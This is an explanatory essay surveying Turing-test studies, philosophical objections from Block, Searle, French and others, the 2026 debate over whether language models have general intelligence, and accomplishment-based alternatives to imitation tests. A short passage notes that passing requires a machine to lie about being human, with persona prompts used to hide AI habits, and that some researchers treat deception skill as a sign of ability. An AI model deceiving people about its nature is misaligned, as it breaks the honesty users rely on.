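Turing chose text partly because it hides the voice. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that respond to speech with speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded 28 people talking with the systems in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 participants then listened to recordings and decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine, giving 2,968 verdicts in all.

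Listeners judged the systems to be human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese. So all nine systems failed, even though the researchers had made the test easier by discarding recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evening out the pauses, and removing many human conversations in which people interrupted each other.

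The systems fell short mostly in how they spoke. Raters scored them close to people on logical coherence and on remembering earlier parts of the conversation. But their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or audibly took a breath. Nobody in this experiment questioned a system and then judged it, so the experiment is closer to a two-party test than to the San Diego games. Still, systems that can pass in text may be easy to recognise when they speak.

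### Single answers and pictures

Most of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues comes from tests in which the judges couldn't ask questions. The researchers collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks, then showed the answers to 1,916 human judges, who had to say whether each came from a person or a machine. Including some trials with AI judges, the total was 72,191 tests. A version of the work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*.

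The preprint's main measure is the average of two percentages: how often judges recognised human answers as human, and how often they recognised machine answers as machine-made. Judges who can't tell the difference score 50%, and perfect judges score 100%.

| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
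| Giving a word associated with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation, read as a transcript | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming the main colour of an image | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three things in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 57% |

These averages are all close to chance, and many of the systems are old. Blenderbot, a chatbot that predates ChatGPT, did particularly well. Judges labelled it human 67% of the time in conversations between two machines, but labelled people human only 64% of the time in conversations between two people. In the phone app, by contrast, interrogators identified GPT-3.5 every time. An interrogator who picks the questions can look for weaknesses that never come up in a polite chat about films or sport.

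The eye-movement result is weak evidence of good imitation, because people are bad at reading eye movements. When the researchers laid the same pattern over different images as a check, judges did no better than chance. They could spot only obvious oddities, such as a gaze that stayed on one random point.

Answers that fool people may still be easy for software to detect. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on labelled answers. It recognised 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones. Blenderbot was the easiest chatbot for the classifier to detect but the hardest for people. However, the classifier was trained on many more labelled examples than the judges had seen. When the researchers gave it only as many as people got in a training session, people did better than the classifier on captions.

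Zhang and colleagues also report that a system's ability to imitate people had little to do with its scores on conventional measures. They compared the two for image captions, which conventional measures score by their similarity to captions people wrote. The model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but judges more often mistook BLIP's captions for human ones. Other pairs of models were equally hard to tell from people but had different scores.

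This fits the distinction between humanlike and human-level performance, but the evidence comes from one task and a few models. A model can be both accurate and humanlike when people mostly give the right answer. In the object task, for example, Detectron was the best imitator and also had outstanding accuracy, and it tended to name the same prominent objects that people name.

### Expert judges

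Findings differ on whether knowing a lot about AI helps people tell machines from humans. In Li and colleagues' speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine answers better than other judges but were no better at recognising human ones. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted an interrogator's accuracy in either the short or the long games.

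One possible reason is that experience teaches people to recognise the usual habits of AI systems, such as a flat voice or stock refusals, and a persona prompt suppresses many of those habits. A model that writes in lower-case slang and claims not to know things gives an experienced user fewer clues. Jones and Bergen also relied on participants' own reports of how much they knew, and had not set out to recruit experts. The most direct test would put AI experts in a live three-party game against a model with a good persona prompt, but none of these experiments did so.

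### Imitating a particular person

It is easier to pass as an unspecified person than as someone the interrogator knows. In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, friends mostly picked the real author over a system built to imitate that author. In a second comparison, the system and one of the author's friends both pretended to be the author, and another friend or colleague had to choose between them. The system won 7 of 10 rounds. It may be a better impersonator than a friend is, but random guessing would produce a result at least that uneven about a third of the time.

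The rules also made impersonators harder to catch. Players had to discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, for at most ten minutes. Wellyanto and colleagues chose this format partly to exclude the personal questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as what the interrogator had given the author for a birthday.

In a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, researchers used about ten years of a volunteer's private messages to generate replies in that person's style. Judges ranked the replies by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. The imitations did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances, who could still tell them from the volunteer's own replies.

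## Whether passing as human shows intelligence

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games, but a win rate alone doesn't show that a machine is intelligent. The usual argument for that conclusion has three steps.

1. Interrogators who may raise any subject can test almost any mental ability in conversation.
2. If they still can't tell a machine from a person, the machine is behaving as an intelligent being would.
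3. The best explanation of such behaviour is that the machine is intelligent.

"Intelligent" here means able to think or reason at all, so a weak student and a brilliant one both qualify. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block's 1981 paper behind much of this debate, distinguishes this sense from the one in which one person is more intelligent than another.

Many people find it obvious that a machine that passes as human is intelligent, but most philosophers who have written about the question don't accept this. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the split with two comparisons. Some philosophers think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing and staying in bed, because he can produce the symptoms without the infection. Others think it is like fluency in Italian. If a man has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense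 to say he was only pretending to be fluent.

### What an interrogator can learn by talking

Turing used an oral exam on a sonnet to illustrate how much a conversation can test. The witness's poem compares someone to a summer's day, and the interrogator asks whether a spring day would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests a winter's day, which does scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The two questions test the witness's ear for metre and its knowledge of what people find flattering.

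The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in a 1985 essay with his "quick-probe assumption". He held that nothing could pass the test without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, so an interrogator can learn a great deal from a few questions. One of his examples, adapted from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is about a committee that denied a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Grammatically, "they" could be either the committee or the group, so a machine has to know something about committees, permits and parades to tell which one it means.

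Dennett also saw how a quick probe can fail. Suppose we call a city great if a visitor on a random day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a difficult French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all this almost certainly offers much more. But a small town could earn the title by hiring some musicians, a few players and a cook, and renting a Rembrandt. Dennett thought an unrestricted Turing test was too demanding to be passed with simple tricks like these.

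His argument requires an interrogator who asks probing questions, and most of the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games just chatted. The questions also have to be new. A language model may have read the answer to Winograd's sentence in one of the many articles that discuss it, but an interrogator can invent a similar sentence in a minute. GPT-4.5's result is therefore good evidence that it can hold a casual conversation, but tests of reasoning would better show whether it can reason.

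Limiting the conversation to one topic weakens the test further. The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, set this limit for each witness. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. On Dennett's view, a program that can discuss only one topic is like the small town with the rented Rembrandt, because the interrogator can't test it on anything else.

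Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford wanted AI researchers to abandon the Turing test. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), they objected that the test is an experiment set up to find no difference, and that its outcome depends on the judges' skill. They also argued that pursuing it would lead researchers to copy human quirks instead of building machines that do useful things people can't. This is a good objection to the test as a research goal, but it doesn't show that a pass would be worthless as evidence, just as a driving test can show that someone drives well even if rehearsing the test route is a bad way to learn.

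### Judges who accept too much or too little

A program can fool even a probing interrogator. Block's example is ELIZA, which looks for key words in what the user types and ranks them. The word "father" outranks "everybody", so if the user types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA asks what else comes to mind about the user's father. If it finds no key word, it may return to something the user typed earlier. Its inventor's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are.

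The recent results support him. Interrogators sometimes picked ELIZA over a real person, but nobody thinks this shows that ELIZA is somewhat intelligent. They also picked GPT-4.5 more often than the person it was compared with, but it can't have been a better example of a thinking thing than a real human.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that thinks well, because they notice that it thinks in a machine-like way. Block argued that changing the question from "Which is the machine?" to "Is this witness as intelligent as an average person?" wouldn't help, because prejudice against machine-like thinking could affect that answer too.

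Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He proposed that a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" without already assuming what intelligence is, but for the sake of argument he supposed that it could be done. He chose "capacity" because an intelligent system may have a reason not to show what it can do. GPT-3.5 lost some games because it announced that it was an AI program, which shows how it tended to behave but very little about its ability.

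This account is much harder to refute. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it's hard to see how anyone could fake the capacity to answer every possible question sensibly. Block then described a machine that has exactly this capacity but no intelligence.

### The lookup table

In Block's thought experiment, a large team writes down every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and stores them in a machine. To make the replies consistent, the team might write whatever Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have answered. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research,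 had mentioned the idea briefly in 1956.

Such a machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but it only searches a list. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance for that conversation.

Block rejected the objection that every computer owes its intelligence to its programmers. He argued that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, just as children do even though their parents taught them a lot. The lookup table is more like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who appears to be a genius until someone finds out how he does it.

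If Block is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. This view needn't favour human brains, because Block ruled out only one way of producing the behaviour. He would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information very differently from us.

The obvious difficulty is the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^80, or 10^320, possible 80-word sequences. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^240 sequences.

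Most of those sequences are gibberish. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Four such sentences make 80 words and can be combined in 10^120 ways, still 10^40 for every atom. For an hour-long conversation of about 100 sentences, Block arbitrarily assumed that only 10^15 of the possible sentences make sense, which gives 10^1500 conversations. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each remark. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences would then multiply the possibilities, but the table would still need about 10^750 entries.

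Block answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could ever build the machine. People who define intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies are making a claim about what the word means, and an imaginary case is enough to refute a definition.

Shieber agrees that the machine is conceivable and that a pass therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a tester only has to deal with machines that could exist. He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which someone becomes convinced of a claim by asking enough questions that a cheat would almost certainly get at least one wrong. If a cheat has an even chance on each question, the chance of getting all of 20 questions right is about one in a million. The remaining doubt makes no practical difference, even though this isn't a logical proof. Shieber argues that a pass can rule out a memorised table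 in much the same way.

Shieber (2014) later calculated how long a test such a machine could pass, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*. He assumed a conversation at 200 words a minute with about 5 bits of information per word, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. Every additional second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He gave the machine a memory the size of the universe, with one bit in each Planck volume, a unit vastly smaller than an atom. That memory could hold replies for at most 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times as wide, the limit would rise by only 0.6 seconds. When Shieber allowed for the time needed to fetch answers from distant parts of the memory, the limit fell to about 27 seconds.

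At that speed, 27 seconds is about 90 words. A typed game of eight messages might contain no more than that, so a brief test doesn't exceed Shieber's outer limit by much, if at all. But nobody can store data at anything near the density that limit assumes. With a trillion bits per cubic centimetre and a machine two miles across, the limit is less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

LLaMA-3.1-405B, which passed Jones and Bergen's test, consists of about 405 billion numbers, few enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. It can't contain a stored reply for every conversation it might have, so it must compute many of its replies from something far more compact. It therefore can't be Block's original machine, but it could still be the hybrid he also proposed, which combines a smaller set of stored conversations with a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. Block thought that intelligence required a certain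 "richness" of information processing and admitted that he couldn't define it. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument and leaves open whether another argument against the test might succeed.

### The Chinese room

In a 1980 paper, John Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and no knowledge of Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes listed as the reply, and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since he has done everything a computer does when it runs one. Pointing to storage limits doesn't answer this argument, because Searle allowed the program to be as sophisticated as anyone likes.

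The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only part of the system. The whole room may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand it though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Others proposed putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, to connect its words with the things they refer to. Searle replied that the cameras would only give him more symbols to manipulate. When critics imagined a program that simulated every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker, he replied that copying the pattern of a brain's activity doesn't reproduce its power to understand.

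I don't think Searle's thought experiment settles much, partly because it relies on our intuitions about something far outside our experience. LLaMA performs roughly two arithmetical operations per stored number to produce each word or part of a word. A man working by hand at one operation a second would need about 25,000 years to produce just one. It's hard to judge confidently what such a process could or couldn't amount to by picturing somebody with a book and a pencil. Shieber goes further and calls Searle's premise an article of faith.

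Searle was also asking about understanding, while many tests of machines measure only capacity. If the Chinese room can correct a contract and explain the changes, it has that capacity, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI requires only capacity. Searle's argument does matter to someone who wants to conclude from a passed test that a machine has a mind.

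### Intelligent machines that would fail

A test can also wrongly reject intelligent machines. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that only a being that had lived a human life could pass a properly conducted Turing test. He compared the Turing test to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. If the islanders decide that something flies only when they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, aeroplanes and bats will fail.

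French's interrogator uses associations that people have without being aware of them. For example, the interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" would be as the name of a teddy bear or of a glamorous film star. The word is made up, but it sounds a bit like "ugly" and also rather cuddly, and people tend to rate it similarly. The interrogator would ask a group of people such questions in advance, then see which witness came closer to their average answers. French thought a machine could match those averages only if it had acquired the same associations by growing up with a human body among other people.

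Language models have weakened this last claim. People's writing contains traces of their associations, and a model trained on a huge amount of it can learn those associations without having had a childhood. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, judges could barely tell machines' word associations from people's. French himself wrote in 2012 that huge collections of data about human life might one day allow a machine to pass.

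But the interrogator in French's test has survey results, and so is more like Zhang and colleagues' classifier than like an individual judge. With enough training, that classifier caught machine-written captions far more often than people did. French also suggested measuring how much faster people recognise a word such as "butter" after seeing a related one such as "bread", and text on the internet doesn't record recognition times directly. Rock climbers could still expose a model by asking about fear. Human writing can therefore replace human experience far more than French expected in 1990, but there is no evidence that it can do so completely.

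None of this affects his main point that a machine could think and still fail the test. Turing had already conceded this. An intelligent visitor from another planet could fail too, because it would have no idea what to call a teddy bear.

Another complaint is that the test treats the two witnesses unequally, because only the machine has to lie about what it is. Turing acknowledged this in a 1952 radio discussion, quoted by Shieber, in which he said that the machine "has to pretend to be a man". A machine that refuses to lie will fail, however intelligent it is. Passing therefore also takes skill at working out what interrogators expect of a human and supplying it. Some researchers regard skill at deception as a sign of advanced ability in its own right, but a machine can be intelligent without using it.

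### The claim that machines already have general intelligence

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence of the human kind. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.) They cite GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They reason that we judge other people's understanding by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and that the evidence adds up even though no single test is decisive. They want to judge machines the same way.

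They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, where breadth covers subjects such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, lists four things that they think general intelligence doesn't require:

- Perfection. Even experts have gaps in their knowledge of their own fields.
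- Universality. Nobody can do every cognitive task, and people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.
- Similarity to humans. The human brain is only one possible design for an intelligent system.
- Superintelligence. A system needn't exceed human abilities, since no person does.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. At the lowest level, which they name after the Turing test, a system passes school exams and converses adequately. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves doctoral problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that language models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would disqualify almost all people.

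People who say that passing as human shows intelligence at least state their standard. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

Some critics think Chen and colleagues use more than one standard. They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Later they dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Daniel Story, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that their definition already uses humans as the standard. If controlling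 one's movements is a cognitive task, a system that can't do it lacks an ability the definition includes. A disembodied alien might be highly intelligent and still not meet the definition.

*Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and colleagues slip from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. The difference is important because one could accept that a language model thinks about many subjects without accepting that its abilities are as broad as a person's and at least as good. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether even humans are truly general. Chen and colleagues mention that view but set it aside, and use humans as their standard example of general intelligence.

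Other critics reject the comparison with how we judge people. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented at Daily Nous, points out that we know before other people speak that they have brains like ours and grew up as we did, so we need little further evidence that they think. He compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. Maudlin goes further and holds that no output could be enough, because Block's table could produce it too. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

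Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks it is circular to infer intelligence from passing as human, because engineers have built language models to produce the signs that testers look for. The objection has force when the sign is fluent, thoughtful-sounding prose, since a program that has learned to predict human writing will produce such prose whether or not it thinks. It has less force when the answer can be wrong, as with a proof of a new theorem, because training a system to sound like a mathematician doesn't make its proofs valid.

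Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, that we can already sufficiently explain what language models do by the fact that engineers optimised them to predict text. He argues that we have no such explanation of human thought, so we need the concept of intelligence for people but not for machines. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

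It isn't clear that any machine could meet this condition, since every machine works by some mechanism. If neuroscientists explained human behaviour completely in terms of nerve cells, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. We can know that a model learned by predicting text without knowing how it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

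Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on well-known tests don't show that a model has it. They describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, but the models gave confident answers even when the researchers had told them that the evidence was uncertain.

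Quattrociocchi and colleagues present this as a reason to look beyond behaviour at the processes underneath. But the experiment revealed the difference through behaviour, which suggests that testers should look at more than final answers, for example at whether a system knows when it doesn't know. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also offer economic evidence, which is weaker. Some of it dates from 2023, well before the models that Chen and colleagues were writing about, and companies may fail to profit from a capable system for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

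*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us, and that such errors alone don't disprove general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad ability. Chen and colleagues therefore need evidence from many areas, and their critics need to show failures that are common or serious enough to count against general intelligence.

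Many AI researchers seem to disagree with Chen and colleagues. In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. According to *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, ZDNet Korea's news report on the comment, Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague definitions, fear of losing jobs to machines, and commercial interests that distort people's judgement.

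The two claims may both be true, and the difference between them need not be explained by fear or money. The respondents were predicting whether one method, building larger versions of existing systems, would lead to AGI. Chen and colleagues were assessing the systems that existed almost a year later, whatever methods had produced them. A researcher could also use "AGI" to mean something that learns continually and works reliably without supervision. That researcher could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still agree that current models have the breadth and depth that Chen and colleagues ask for. The claims would contradict each other only if both groups had the same definition in mind and the models had met it through scaling alone. To find out whether the groups disagree, someone would have to show researchers the definition in the *Nature* comment and ask whether today's models meet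 it.

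## Tests that ask for accomplishments instead of imitation

An accomplishment test judges a system by what it gets done, whether or not it seems human. Many critics of the Turing test prefer this approach because a machine could pass as human without being able to run a shop, or run a shop well while obviously being a machine. Fortune (2023) quoted Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as complaining that the Turing test shows nothing about what a system can do or understand, or about whether it can plan far ahead.

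As with medical exams, a result that shows an ability in people may not show it in a machine. A person who runs a profitable bakery can almost certainly plan, do sums and handle an angry customer, but a machine might make the same profit without some of those abilities.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two:

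- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program has to say what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who used a similar example about a committee that denied a group a parade permit. "They" is the group if the permit was denied because "they advocated violence," and the committee if it was denied because "they feared violence."

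The pairs block some easy tricks. Both sentences have the same grammar, so a program that always chooses the first noun scores 50%. A person gets both right by knowing that big things don't fit into small ones. Each question has one correct answer, so the test needs no judge and doesn't require the program to lie.

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance scored 57.1% on the original 285 Winograd schema examples in 2018. A year later, a version of the language model RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the successful systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then trained further on problems of this kind.

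A language model can solve such a problem by substituting each noun for "it" and choosing the more probable version. A model that does this well may have learned facts about trophies and suitcases from its training text, which would be a kind of common sense. It may instead have learned which words tend to go together, in which case it would fail if the same facts appeared in an unfamiliar form. A score of 90% is compatible with both explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* favours the second, in which the test has weaknesses that a system can exploit without human-level intelligence.

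Testers could also ask the program to explain its answers, but this adds work. If the program picks an explanation from a list, someone has to write the list, and good schemas are already hard to write. If it explains in its own words, someone has to judge the explanation, and the test loses the simple marking that made it attractive.

Levesque's test relied on the inference that, because people need common sense to solve its problems, any machine that solves them must have common sense too. The practical tests below rely on the same kind of inference, but their tasks are longer, messier and harder to do by exploiting patterns in text.

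### Tests that need a body

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) proposed the most demanding of these tests, the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must be able to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from a real person's behavior. The test still involves imitation, but it covers everything people do, not just what they type. The robot doesn't have to look human or have Einstein's abilities, which almost no human has.

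Harnad wanted the test to include a body because he thought words get their meaning partly from contact with things. He compared a machine that has only text to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language, where every definition leads to more unknown words. A robot that can pick out a cup when it hears "cup" can connect the word to an object instead of only to other words.

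He also thought a body would protect the test against Searle's Chinese room argument, in which Searle follows every step of a program and then reports that he understands no Chinese. If the machine also has to see, and Searle only works with the numbers that come from its camera, he leaves out part of what the robot does. If he does the camera's part too, by looking, then he sees and can't truthfully report that he doesn't.

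The Total Turing Test covers every human ability, so a machine could hardly pass it without having those abilities. Harnad conceded that it can't prove the robot has a mind, since a robot could act exactly as if it were in pain and feel nothing. The larger problem is that many intelligent systems would fail. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, calls the test needlessly limiting because only a robot that can move around could pass. Taken literally, it would also fail a blind person. Harnad answered that researchers should reproduce the normal case before the exceptions. That is reasonable advice for building a model of the mind, but the test is still a poor guide to whether an unusual system is intelligent.

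Harnad found it hard to imagine that a machine could chat sensibly about objects forever without having encountered any. GPT-5 passed a 15-minute text test without a body. Harnad was describing a pen pal whom nobody could unmask in a lifetime, so this result doesn't refute him, but machines have got further with text alone than his argument would suggest.

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a much smaller test. A robot enters a house it has never seen, finds the kitchen, works out which tools and ingredients it needs, and makes a cup of coffee. The test should require the robot to recognise objects, handle them and adapt to an unfamiliar place.

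Making coffee is easier for a robot than finding what it needs in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Robots Make Cappuccinos At This New San Francisco Cafe* (Vanian, 2017) describes a café where a robotic arm prepared the drinks. The arm worked in a space designed for it, so it never had to look for the cups. A Cornell University robot came closer to the full task by using written instructions to make a latte on a machine it had never seen, Evertiq reported. However, it didn't have to find the kitchen, and it took about eight hours, according to Hernandez in *This roboservant will learn how to make you coffee*.

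In a small prediction market that listed the coffee test as unpassed, the estimated chance of a pass before 2029 was at one point 56%. A pass would need careful checking. A company could train a robot only to make coffee, in several thousand kitchens, and it would then do well in a new kitchen but be unable to make toast. The company could also have an employee steer the robot by remote control whenever it got stuck. Wozniak's wording sets no time limit, so the Cornell robot's eight hours wouldn't disqualify it.

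### A simulated home

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test for breadth without building a robot for every candidate. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) The system would put an artificial agent into a three-dimensional virtual world that follows physical laws and contains other agents, some controlled by people in virtual-reality headsets.

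One such test defines a task as a set of starting states and a set of target states. For example, the starting states might be all the scenes in which a certain cup is empty, and the target states all those in which it is full of water. In social tasks, the states also include what agents believe, such as where somebody thinks the cup is. By varying the objects, rooms and beliefs, the test's software can generate as many new tasks as the testers want, so a developer can't train an agent on the exact scenes in the test.

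The agent gets a level from one to five for vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, according to the hardest tasks it can complete. It also gets a level for its values, which testers measure without giving it instructions. They might leave a cup on the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. Peng and colleagues think that an agent in a real home will face situations nobody prepared it for, such as a crying baby or a small child who asks for sharp scissors, and will have to decide for itself what needs doing.

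They argue that no fixed number of tasks can show generality, because if 100 tasks aren't enough, 101 won't be either. The same argument would show that no number of grains of sand makes a heap. They also accept that testers can only run a finite sample. Nor are unlimited tasks necessarily varied. Software can place a cup in a million positions, but an agent that handles all of them has shown only that it can handle cups.

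An agent could score well on values because it has learned to move cups away from edges, without caring about safety or even knowing that cups break. Conversely, a capable agent that is indifferent to people would leave the baby crying and score poorly, but people can be indifferent to others and still be intelligent. The values score is useful to someone who wants to let the agent into a house, but it should stay separate from the measure of the agent's ability.

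The planned platform also includes an adapter. If a model lacks one of the abilities, such as vision, the adapter supplies it from a built-in library so the model can still take the test. Testers would then have to work out how much of the result came from the model and how much from the platform.

### Employment and education

In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test. Machines pass when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they can do acceptably measures their progress. The test addresses something close to what most people want to know about AI, and employers already have ways to judge whether someone does a job acceptably.

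A machine can take over a job without having the abilities of the person who did it. Push buttons replaced lift operators, who watched the floors, greeted passengers and closed the doors, but nobody thinks a lift with buttons is as intelligent as an operator. If forty separate machines each did one of a hundred jobs, the score would be 40%, yet none of them would have any general ability. Nilsson preferred to build general systems that could learn a job as people do, which avoids this problem, but nobody can tell from the score alone which kind of machine earned it. The test can also underrate a machine. A program might diagnose patients better than most doctors and still be unable to work as one, because the law reserves the job for licensed people.

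Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested that a robot should enrol at a university, attend classes as human students do, and get a degree. A student has to learn many subjects over several years, follow lectures, work with others and meet deadlines. The test is meant to show that a machine can learn, but a language model may know most of the syllabus on the first day and could get its degree without learning anything from the classes. To deal with this, an examiner could test the system at the start of each course and count only the improvement.

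By October 2025, Metaculus listed an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna as one of the factors under its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). Admission also depends on what a university will allow, however, and Goertzel's condition was that the machine earn a degree.

### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman proposes giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn the money into $1 million. According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the system would research an opportunity in online retail, design a product and find a manufacturer. Suleyman thinks passing would show "artificial capable intelligence", his term for the ability to set goals and carry out complex tasks with very little human help. He considers this a nearer and more useful target than AGI.

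In 2023 he expected AI to be creating and selling products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that in January 2026 he, then head of AI at Microsoft, still described the test as the next milestone to watch for. By then he had added that the system must make the money legally.

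An agent can make the money legally without any skill. If it stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying ten times the stake, it will pass 10% of the time, or slightly less often at a casino, which takes a cut. If ten developers each entered an agent that did only this, there would be a 65% chance of at least one pass. The original version of the test rules out casinos by specifying a retail business, but a product can also sell because of a lucky trend.

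More trials would help separate skill from luck. If an agent had a 10% chance of passing by luck, it would need to pass at least 5 of 20 trials before testers could reject luck as the explanation at the usual 5% threshold. Those trials would require $2 million in starting capital and take months, and agents selling similar products at the same time might compete with one another.

Many capable systems would fail Suleyman's test, which requires turning $100,000 into $1 million. A shopkeeper who reliably turns $100,000 into $200,000 has a talent for business, and so would a machine that did the same. Pantsar asks how many humans could pass the test, and doubts whether successful investing requires intelligence at all. A better version would give experienced entrepreneurs the same money and time as the machine, run each case several times, and compare typical returns instead of setting a fixed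 target.

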